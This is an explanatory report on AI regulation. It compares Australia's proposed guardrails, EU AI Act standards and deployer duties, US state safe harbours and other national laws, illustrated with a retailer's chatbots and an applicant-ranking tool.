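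Guardrail 8 of the proposals would have required deployers of high-risk systems to report adverse incidents and significant failures to the developer, which could then improve the product. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources defined developers broadly enough to include the vendor here, so one retailer's report could have helped all ten. Developers would also have had to tell deployers about a system's data sources, limitations and risks. Under a voluntary standard, a small retailer can ask for this information, but it has little bargaining power if a large developer refuses.

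The reporting duty had two limits. It covered high-risk systems, so it might not have applied to an assistant that only answers questions about product returns. Because reports went to the developer, a retailer using another vendor's product would have learned nothing from them. A public register of incidents would fix the second problem, but it would also give firms more reason not to report borderline cases.

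### What counted as high-risk

The paper proposed two routes into the mandatory guardrails. The first depended on how an organisation uses a system. Organisations would have had to consider the risk of:

- unjustified harm to people's human rights;
- harm to their physical or mental health or safety;
- adverse legal effects, defamation or similarly significant effects on a person;
- harm to groups, or to the collective rights of cultural groups;
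- harm to the wider economy, society, environment or rule of law.

Under a sixth principle, they were to weigh how severe and widespread each harm would be. An automated service that decides whether job applicants are suitable would be high-risk, and so might a rostering system that ignores employees' caring duties. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not be. The retailer's ranking tool is high-risk under these principles. Its kettle assistant probably isn't, because the loss from a wrong warranty answer is small, even though the answer affects someone's legal rights.

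The second route covered general-purpose models whatever their use, on the grounds that nobody can foresee all their uses. Borrowing from Canada's bill, the department defined such a model as one that people can use or adapt for use "for a variety of purposes", directly or inside other systems. Almost any LLM fits that description. The paper was inconsistent about how many of these models to include. In one passage the government limited the category to "advanced, highly-capable" models, in another it proposed to cover all general-purpose models, and in a consultation question it raised the idea of a threshold, such as 10^25 or 10^26 calculations used in training.

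### Three ways to make the guardrails law

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources offered three legal options and did not choose between them.

| Option | What Parliament would do | Who would enforce it | Main advantage | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain-specific | Add guardrails to existing laws, one at a time | Existing regulators | Businesses already know these laws | Slow and uneven; some regulators may not make it a priority |
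| Framework law | Define high-risk use and the guardrails once, then amend other laws to refer to them | Existing regulators, using existing penalties | The same definitions in every sector | No force until another law refers to it; gaps in regulators' powers remain |
| AI Act | Create duties and penalties in one new law | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing ones | Consistent enforcement, and duties that reach developers | Possible duplication; a regulator takes time and money to set up |

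Under the first option, the retailer might face one version of the guardrails for its ranking tool, through employment and discrimination law, and another for its assistant, through consumer law. The third option would avoid this inconsistency and would give way to existing laws that were already as strict. The department modelled it on the Canadian bill that died in 2025, so no country had tested that design. Under the second option, Parliament would have had to pass the framework and then amend the other laws before deployers had any new duty.

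### The objection to the definitions

Much of the opposition concerned the scope of the guardrails. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) supported clear, risk-based regulation but wanted the framework to stay flexible. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Response to the Proposal Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI* made no recommendations but asked for more clarity, starting with the term "general-purpose AI". The proposal paper used the term loosely. It described general-purpose models as "AI systems", although its own definitions separated a model, such as GPT-4, from a system built around one, such as ChatGPT. This distinction determines who has to comply. Duties attached to the model would fall mainly on its developer, while duties attached to every system containing such a model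 would apply even to a retailer whose assistant gives opening hours.

Definitions also become outdated. A threshold based on training computation identifies the most capable models only until developers learn to build equally capable ones with less. A list of high-risk uses leaves out any that nobody had thought of when Parliament passed it.

The department had anticipated much of this. It preferred principles to a fixed list because a list may catch harmless uses in a sensitive field and miss new risky ones elsewhere. If Parliament still wanted a list, it could add exemptions like the EU's, which cover narrow procedural tasks and work that prepares for a human assessment. The department also asked the public for examples of low-risk uses that the rules might catch by mistake. For general-purpose models, it suggested that developers deal with all foreseeable uses while each deployer assesses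 only its own. The retailer with the opening-hours assistant would have had very little to do if the final law had made this division clear.

This is a good answer to the objection that the rules cover too much, but it has a drawback. With a list, the retailer can check whether it is covered. Under principles, it has to judge for itself what counts as a "significant" effect, and a firm that wants to avoid the duties will decide that its own effects are not significant. Parliament could reduce the problem by combining the two, with a short list of uses that are always high-risk and principles for the rest.

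A binding law need not become outdated as technology changes, because Parliament does not have to write every detail into the statute. Australia's Online Safety Act, which took effect in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT, lets industry bodies draft codes that become enforceable once the eSafety Commissioner, the online safety regulator, registers them. The commissioner asked for the draft code for search engines to be changed to cover generative AI and registered the new version in September 2023. It came into force in March 2024. The code covers a narrow set of harms, mainly child sexual abuse and terrorist material, on which there is little disagreement. A code on how often a shop's AI assistant may misstate a warranty would probably take longer to agree.

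## The case for laws that rely on standards

A law can also rely on a detailed standard that, unlike Australia's online safety codes, stays voluntary. The legislature states a duty, the standard describes one way to meet it, and an organisation that follows the standard gains some legal protection. An organisation may instead use its own method if it can show that the method works.

Since 1985, the EU has written product laws that set "essential requirements", for instance that a toy must not catch fire easily, and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. These are European standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal and that firms may use to show they comply with the law. The EU's 2024 AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit.

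The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, agrees with supporters of binding rules that existing law is insufficient for AI. Its *AI Act* page gives hiring decisions as an example. But in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission argued that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise".

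Standards bodies emphasise legal certainty. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents harmonised standards as a way to turn regulation into usable engineering practice. The European consumer body ANEC also took part, and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* that it pushed for clear requirements that strengthen consumer protection. A standard can specify what to measure and how, which gives a consumer group more to check than a statute that requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

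### From request to presumption

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. An AI standard passes through five steps before it has legal effect:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for standards on named subjects. It sent its first AI request on 22 May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and replaced it in June 2025. The ten subjects are risk management, data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
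2. **Drafting.** Experts write the text in a joint committee called JTC 21 and decide by consensus. They apply to join through their national standards bodies. Seven Commission officials follow the work as observers, but they neither vote nor draft.
3. **Comment and approval.** Anyone may comment on the draft during a public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC then approve and publish the standard.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard does what the law requires. Under its checklist, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. The Commission can refuse a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.
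5. **Citation.** The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. If the European Parliament or a member state objects later, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Citation creates a presumption of conformity, so regulators presume that a firm following the standard complies with the law unless they can show otherwise. The presumption comes from the European Union's *Article 40 Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables* (2024), a provision of the AI Act, and applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as a shift in the burden of proof. Suppose the vendor of the retailer's applicant-ranking tool sells it in the EU and keeps records as a harmonised standard prescribes. A regulator who thinks the records are too thin has to prove it. If the vendor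 had designed its own record-keeping, it would have to persuade the regulator that the records were good enough.

The presumption gives a supplier less protection against a customer's claim. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder sued its supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building. The EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, but that the presumption did not settle whether the stone was of merchantable quality under the contract. By the same reasoning, the retailer could still sue its vendor over a faulty ranking tool that met every standard.

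### The standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards and then an extended deadline in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). When about a dozen officials reviewed the drafts in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together.

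CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up their work on the standards on 30 October 2025. In *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime*, Prickett told compliance managers to expect the first one by the end of 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted that standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026 and published it the same month. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, after the Commission's decision citing it appeared in the Official Journal. The other standards were still in development that month, nearly three and a half years after the first request.

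Late standards helped to postpone the law. The AI Act's duties for uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026, but the EU had not yet cited any standards for them. In 2025 the Commission proposed that firms should have to comply only once standards and other support were ready, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In July 2026 the EU moved the start of these duties to December 2027. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators attributed the postponement to late standards, national authorities' delays in setting up supervision, and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

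A law has a serious weakness if its duties cannot start until a committee finishes writing standards, because firms that dislike the duties then have a reason to let the committee work slowly. The AI Act provides a remedy by letting the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any and might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

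The October citation has changed little for deployers so far. EN 18286 applies to the vendor of the ranking tool, or to the retailer if its own engineers build the tool. It has no legal role for the kettle assistant, which is not a high-risk system.

The retailer cannot rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead. The Commission examined that standard and ruled it unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management duty, because the standard and the Act have different aims and define risk differently. ISO generally defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A tool that ranks good applicants too low because they have foreign names harms those applicants, even if the retailer fills every job and meets all its objectives.

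### The code of practice

Developers of general-purpose models, such as the LLM behind the retailer's assistant, also have duties under the AI Act. But there is no harmonised standard for meeting these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. It instead points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025.

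The code is voluntary because the duties are in the statute and the code only describes one way to meet them. If the Commission had made the whole code compulsory, it would have imposed detailed obligations that the EU's legislators had not voted on. Meta broke no law when it declined to sign in 2025, but it still had to comply with the Act.

The AI Act lets a company that signs the code rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate means. Signing does not give a company a presumption of conformity, which the Commission's FAQ describes as unique to harmonised standards. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, and it has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

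In exchange, signatories accept fairly detailed commitments. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires developers of the most capable models to decide who oversees their risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is done properly. Developers must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for allocating the four responsibilities, because the Commission thought this part most needed clarifying. Signatories therefore still have to work out what parts of the code mean.

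### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

American legislators have tried a simpler version, the safe harbour, which protects an organisation from liability if it followed a named standard.

The two-firm example from the case for binding obligations, in which a firm gained 4.5 by skipping its tests, shows why this might work. Suppose a vague law exposes an untested firm to an expected penalty of 6. A firm that has tested still expects to pay 2, because a court may find its tests inadequate. Testing then saves 6 − 2 = 4 in penalties, which is less than 4.5, so the firm skips it. If a safe harbour cuts the tested firm's penalty to zero, testing saves 6 and the firm tests. The benefit disappears if firms can satisfy the standard with paperwork alone, because a firm that can get the same protection for 1 will not spend 3 on testing.

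The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids businesses from developing or deploying AI for certain purposes, including unlawful discrimination. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A business escapes liability if it both "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework for AI risk, and discovers the violation itself through an internal review. The Act separately protects businesses that discover a violation through testing or feedback from others.

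A court would have to decide what substantial compliance means for a profile with some 200 suggested actions and no pass mark. Because the defence refers to the latest version, NIST can change what Texas businesses have to do without a vote in the Texas legislature.

The retailer may never need this defence, because the Texas Act forbids discrimination only where the business intended it, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. If the ranking tool unintentionally ranks women lower, the retailer has probably not broken this law, though it may have broken older discrimination law.

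Colorado's 2024 AI law imposed a broader duty, which gave firms more reason to use a standard. Deployers had to take reasonable care when they used AI for important decisions about people. As Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains, they could show this care by maintaining a risk-management programme consistent with NIST's framework.

The governor removed that option on 14 May 2026 by signing a replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the required risk-management programme and the affirmative defences (arguments that defeat a claim even when the alleged facts are true). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits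 Reset on AI Regulation* describes the loss of the defences as less significant than it looks. That seems right, since a firm with no duty of care has much less need to prove it took care.

According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026), Colorado gives firms 60 days' notice and an opportunity to fix problems before it takes action. Firms get this opportunity even if they have never followed NIST's framework, so it does not reward following a standard beforehand.

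### Legal force without an AI statute

Contracts and general law can give a voluntary text force too, though most of the clear examples come from outside AI.

Falsely claiming to meet a standard can count as misleading conduct. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission settled with Henry Schein Practice Solutions, which sold software to dentists and advertised that its encryption met industry standards. The commission alleged that the software used a weaker method than the one NIST recommended, and the company paid $250,000. No comparable case over a claim to follow an AI framework has come to light. A company can avoid this risk by making no claims about its practices, so the rule against misleading claims may discourage openness as well as false advertising.

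Courts may treat a standard as evidence of what reasonable care required. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2002), a girl broke her leg on a school's climbing bars, and the trial judge kept the jury from hearing about national playground safety guidelines because they did not bind the school. South Carolina's Supreme Court held that the jury should have heard the evidence. A customer who suffers a serious loss could likewise cite guardrail 4 and ask why the retailer released its assistant without the testing that a government standard recommends. The retailer could cite the same guardrail in its defence if it had tested properly. This is an argument by analogy, because no reported negligence judgment is known to have depended on an AI standard.

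Contracts can enforce a standard much more directly. The big card companies wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, and shops' contracts with the banks that process their payments require them to follow it. After criminals stole card data from the American shoe retailer Genesco in 2010, Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million over alleged breaches of the standard, and the banks recovered the money from Genesco under their contracts. Genesco denied breaking the standard and sued Visa.

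A contract can also move costs away from whoever caused the harm. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's new law limits this by voiding any clause that claims to indemnify a party for its own discriminatory acts involving automated decision-making technology. The vendor of a ranking tool could not use such a clause to make the retailer pay for the vendor's discrimination.

Insurers that ask about safety practices can contest a policy if the answers were false. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity at login, but after a ransomware attack Travelers found that this protected only its firewall, and both sides agreed to cancel the policy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has written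 a standard called AIUC-1 and links insurance for AI agents to audits against it. This insurance affects only deployers who want to buy it.

Contracts and insurance do little for the retailer's job applicants, who sign no contract with the vendor and do not see the insurance forms.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the writing of the EU's AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients.

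The Commission replied that industry's central role is reasonable because firms have the expertise and are the main users of the standards. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence, because an "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission holds no official figures, and the experts' code of conduct bars them from identifying one another when they repeat what was said in meetings.

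Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286. The EU also pays organisations that represent consumers, workers, small firms and the environment to take part in standards work, including an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC. The money helps, but these groups still find it difficult to keep up with long and costly procedures.

The Commission's review is a further check on industry, since the Commission found faults in the drafts and rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality-management duty. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 she found no maladministration and considered the review meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

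### Paying to read the rules

Statutes are free to read, but standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling standards. DIN (2026), Germany's standards body, lists the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. That is a small sum compared with what the vendor of a ranking tool will spend on staff time for compliance, but it matters more to a rejected applicant or to a charity that wants to compare a dozen standards.

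The Court of Justice has answered much of this objection. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it held that the public interest in free access to the law required disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must therefore disclose a standard once the Official Journal has cited it, as it now has EN 18286. The Commission still withholds drafts, minutes and experts' contributions because it considers that they are not law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially, so outsiders can read the finished standard but cannot learn who argued for a weaker version. The ruling also does not help deployers that want to follow ISO/IEC 42001, which they still have to buy.

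### A sound process and a faulty product

A firm can follow its procedures and still sell a product that does not work, or pass an audit while hiding what it sells. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, was auditing its quality system under EU law. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that certification bodies had no general duty to examine devices or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The EU has since required surprise audits and sample tests for riskier medical devices, so legislators can fix this weakness.

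EN 18286 is a process standard too. Under the Commission's checklist, requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the firm, but the AI Act requires a quality-management system, and a standard for that has to describe how a firm works. Its defenders can fairly say that such a system produces the test records a regulator needs. They can also fairly say that the presumption of conformity extends only to the duties the standard covers, so a vendor that follows EN 18286 gets no presumption that its ranking tool is accurate.

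The requested standards on accuracy and robustness could address the product more directly. One could require the test with paired job applications and specify how many pairs to use and how to report the differences in rank. Setting a single acceptable difference for every employer and job would be harder. Without one, vendors could still choose their own limits, as they can under ISO/IEC 42001.

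## What AI laws require of deployers

Parts of the EU's AI Act already apply to companies that run language-model applications, although most of the supporting standards are unfinished. Suppose the appliance retailer opens shops in Ireland and uses the same RAG software there for three tasks. One copy answers staff questions from company policies, another answers customers' questions from the warranty terms, and a third ranks job applications by comparing them with the job description. The legal duties for these nearly identical systems differ a great deal because the Act classifies a system mainly by its intended purpose.

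The Act covers providers and deployers based outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. For the transparency duties, the Commission limits this to use that a foreign deployer could foresee, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). Those duties therefore probably apply to an Australian website that takes orders from France, but not to one that a French tourist happens to consult.

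The EU changed several of the Act's duties and dates in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the old and new wording together.

### Who counts as the provider

The retailer first has to know whether it is a provider, a deployer or both, because the provider has the duty to tell customers they are dealing with a chatbot. A vendor that sells a finished assistant is its provider. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains that an organisation is also a provider if it has a system built for it and puts it into use under its own brand. A retailer is both provider and deployer if its own engineers build the website assistant or if it commissions one under its own name.

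It is less clear whether a retailer counts as a provider when it buys a standard chatbot and adds its logo. The definition covers a company that "has an AI system … developed", which fits a commissioned chatbot better than an off-the-shelf one. Given this uncertainty, it is safer for the retailer to check that the required notice appears.

### Telling people they are dealing with AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and accessible and appear by the first interaction. Providers can leave it out only if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI.

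The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties but do not bind courts. When the Commission approved the text on 20 July, it stated in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By November, the Commission described them as adopted on its website and offered the translations there.

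The Commission reads the "obvious" exception narrowly. Mishcon de Reya quote the test as "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the expected audience. Coding assistants meet this test. A shop's chatbot probably doesn't, because customers who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one in a particular conversation. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) adds that neither a sentence buried in the terms and conditions nor calling the software an "assistant" is enough. In most cases, one prominent notice before the first exchange, such as "You are chatting with an AI system", is sufficient. Systems that deal with vulnerable people may need to repeat it.

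The same duty applies to the staff assistant, because the people it covers include employees. The retailer could argue that staff obviously know the tool is AI because it was introduced to them that way, but adding a one-line notice to the chat window is easier.

The Commission also expects AI agents to disclose whom they act for. If the website assistant emails couriers to arrange returns, it should tell the couriers' staff that it is an AI system acting on the retailer's behalf.

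### Marking the text

Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect that AI produced it. The mark might be data attached to a file or a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Providers must also give people who see the content a way to check for the mark. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market. This four-month extension did not cover the other transparency duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

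A RAG assistant usually answers by paraphrasing its documents. The guidelines exempt grammar correction and translation, but require a mark on AI-generated summaries and on paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure. Most warranty answers therefore seem to need a mark, though very short outputs such as captions do not.

Technical output that stays inside an organisation is exempt, but the policy assistant is unlikely to qualify. William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations*, which discusses the draft guidelines, describes this exemption as limited to strictly technical material for a restricted group of professionals. An answer about parental leave is not technical, and any employee can read or forward it.

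A provider can rely on marking that the model developer has built in, but it must still show that the marking complies. A retailer that built its own assistant can hardly do this without the developer's help. It needs a contract that requires the developer to mark the output, and evidence that the mark remains after the retailer's software reformats the answer.

### What Article 50 requires of the deployer itself

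A retailer that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, and has few duties under Article 50 of the EU AI Act. Deployers must label deepfakes, tell people when they use AI to recognise their emotions or categorise them from biometric data, and label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The last duty might cover a notice on the retailer's website about kettles that catch fire, but normally would not cover a chatbot's private reply to a customer about a kettle.

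The retailer does not have to label the fire notice if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. But William Fry reports that the review has to be substantive and include fact-checking. The exemption no longer applies if an LLM substantively changes the notice after a manager has approved it.

The Commission has also published a voluntary code on marking and labelling. According to Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires providers to use several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts. Regulators will judge signatories mainly on whether they have carried out the code's measures. Other companies should compare their own methods with the code and expect more detailed questions. Signing would change little for a deployer that publishes neither deepfakes nor public-interest text.

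### AI literacy

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied to every deployer since 2 February 2025, whatever the system's risk. It originally required deployers to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff, as far as they could. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by citing the burden on smaller firms.

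The measures must take account of what staff already know and whom the system affects. The retailer might show support staff how an assistant can misread a returns policy, and teach recruiters how a ranking tool can reproduce bias. The Act does not require a specific course, a set number of hours or an exam.

### The ranking tool is high-risk

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk classification if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically evaluates them using personal data. A tool that scores applicants on their experience and skills almost certainly profiles them.

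Leaving the final decision to a manager does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidance classifies a system by its intended purpose, which a human reviewer cannot change. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) applies this to recruitment, where a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a decision that a person makes.

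The Act required guidance on these classifications by 2 February 2026. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

From 2 December 2027, Article 26 will require the retailer to:

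- use the tool according to the provider's instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that the data it feeds in is relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls that data;
- monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them;
- inform applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them;
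- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work;
- cooperate with regulators.

If the retailer has reason to think the tool presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and tell the regulator and either the provider or the distributor. It must also report serious incidents immediately. These include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the retailer would have to report finding that the tool unlawfully ranks women lower. Australia's proposed guardrail 8 would have required it to report such incidents to the developer, while Article 26 requires it to tell the regulator as well.

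Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right covers most of the high-risk systems the Act lists. A rejected applicant could ask what part the tool played in the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This would make it easier for her to prove her case, which supporters of binding rules stress is difficult, but the explanation would come from the company she suspects.

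Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of systems that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The assessment must identify who is likely to be affected, how the system could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The retailer does not need an assessment for hiring, but it would need one if it used an LLM to assess the creditworthiness of customers who want to pay in instalments.

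### An exemption for older systems

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 only if the design later changes significantly. A retailer may therefore be able to use a ranking tool that was on the market by then without any of these high-risk duties. Public authorities and their providers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

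The exemption covers a type of product, including copies sold after the deadline. If a vendor lawfully sells the first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027, it can sell more copies of the same design in 2028. As Article 111(2) is worded, a retailer that buys one then is also exempt. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid improving the design afterwards.

This exemption may matter less for LLM products than for other software, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a new model could well count as a significant change. A retailer that wants to rely on it would need the vendor to document every update.

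### How a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the much heavier duties of a high-risk system's provider if it does any of the following:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract may allocate the duties differently.
2. It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk.

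The third case is the easiest to fall into with an LLM, because the software accepts almost any instruction. Suppose a recruiter uploads 200 applications to the policy assistant and types, "Rank these people for the Cork shop." If the retailer adopts this method for shortlisting, it has arguably changed the assistant's purpose without writing any code and, once the high-risk rules apply, become the provider of a recruitment system.

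The retailer would then need a risk-management system, technical documentation, a quality-management system, a conformity assessment and an entry in the EU's database. It would also need to test the tool before use against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", much as Australia's guardrail 4 recommends. Companies that buy a policy assistant will rarely have any of this ready.

The original vendor normally has to help. The 2026 amendments specify that it must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly prohibited customers from turning the product into a high-risk system. A careful vendor will include this prohibition in its terms, so a retailer that ignores it may take on all the provider's duties without a right to the information it needs.

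The simplest protection is to give staff a list of permitted uses that excludes recruitment and decisions about individual employees. A deployer could also block CV uploads, although staff could still paste in the text.

### One program, three uses

In the comparison below, the provider is the vendor if the retailer bought a finished product, and the retailer if it built or commissioned the product.

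| Duty under the AI Act | Internal policy assistant | Customer-service chatbot | Tool that ranks job applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support staff's AI literacy: provider and deployer, since 2 February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI: provider, since 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless obvious to staff | Yes | Yes for anyone who converses with it, unless obvious |
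| Mark generated text: provider, since 2 August 2026 (2 December for older systems) | Yes, outside the narrow technical exemption | Yes | Yes for written summaries of applicants; probably not for a bare score |
| Test against thresholds set in advance: provider, from 2 December 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| Oversight, monitoring, logs and incident reports: deployer, from 2 December 2027 | No | No | Yes |
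| Tell people that the system is used in decisions about them: deployer, from 2 December 2027 | No | No | Yes |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights: deployer, from 2 December 2027 | No | No | No, for an ordinary private employer |

The first two columns apply only while the uses stay as described. The assistant that explains the leave policy would become high-risk if it also assigned shifts based on each employee's past behaviour, as would the chatbot if it also decided who could buy on credit.

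Article 5 prohibits a few practices for any AI system. Employers may not use AI to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. That ban has applied since February 2025, so a retailer should be wary of a recruitment product marketed as detecting enthusiasm in a candidate's voice. Another ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers using AI to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer violates it only if it uses the system for that purpose.

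### The fines

| Breach | Maximum fine for a large company |
| --- | --- |
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| Transparency duties (Article 50) and high-risk deployers' duties (Article 26) | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher |
| Misleading information given to authorities on request | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher |

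For small and medium-sized firms, the maximum fine is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up, except for prohibited practices. A retailer with turnover of €100 million that omits a required chatbot notice faces a maximum of €15 million if it counts as a large company and €3 million if it counts as a small mid-cap. Authorities must also consider how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and whether the company cooperated.

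Articles 4 and 27 are not among the duties that carry the €15 million maximum fine. A retailer that never trains its staff therefore faces no fine set at EU level, at least where a national authority supervises it. Member states can set their own penalties for any breach of the Act, so whether the retailer can be fined may vary by country.

### South Korea, two American states and China

Other governments have chosen narrower duties, lower penalties or both.

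| Law | Who is bound | What they must do | Highest penalty | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it | Tell users in advance about generative or "high-impact" AI and label generated output; for high-impact uses, such as hiring and lending, also manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
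| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Developers and deployers doing business in Texas | Not use AI with intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm, violence or crime; government agencies and health-care providers must disclose AI use | US$200,000 for a breach that cannot be cured; up to US$40,000 a day if a breach continues | 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado's 2026 replacement for its AI Act | Developers and deployers of automated technology used in important decisions about people | Deployers must give notice, explain the technology's role after an adverse decision, and offer correction of wrong data and human review | US$20,000 per violation, under consumer-protection law | 1 January 2027, unless a court delays it |
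| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services | Organisations that offer such services to the public in mainland China | Prevent unlawful content, protect personal information, handle complaints, improve accuracy and label output | No fine of their own, but authorities can suspend a service; up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under the personal-information law | 15 August 2023; detailed labelling rules on 1 September 2025 |

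In South Korea, the retailer would have to tell customers about the chatbot. A company that only uses bought software for its own work generally counts as a "user" and has no duties under the Act, so the Act imposes few requirements on the internal assistant. The same distinction weakens protection for job applicants, because an employer that buys a ranking tool for its own hiring may have no duties under the Act, even though the tool's vendor has to manage the risks.

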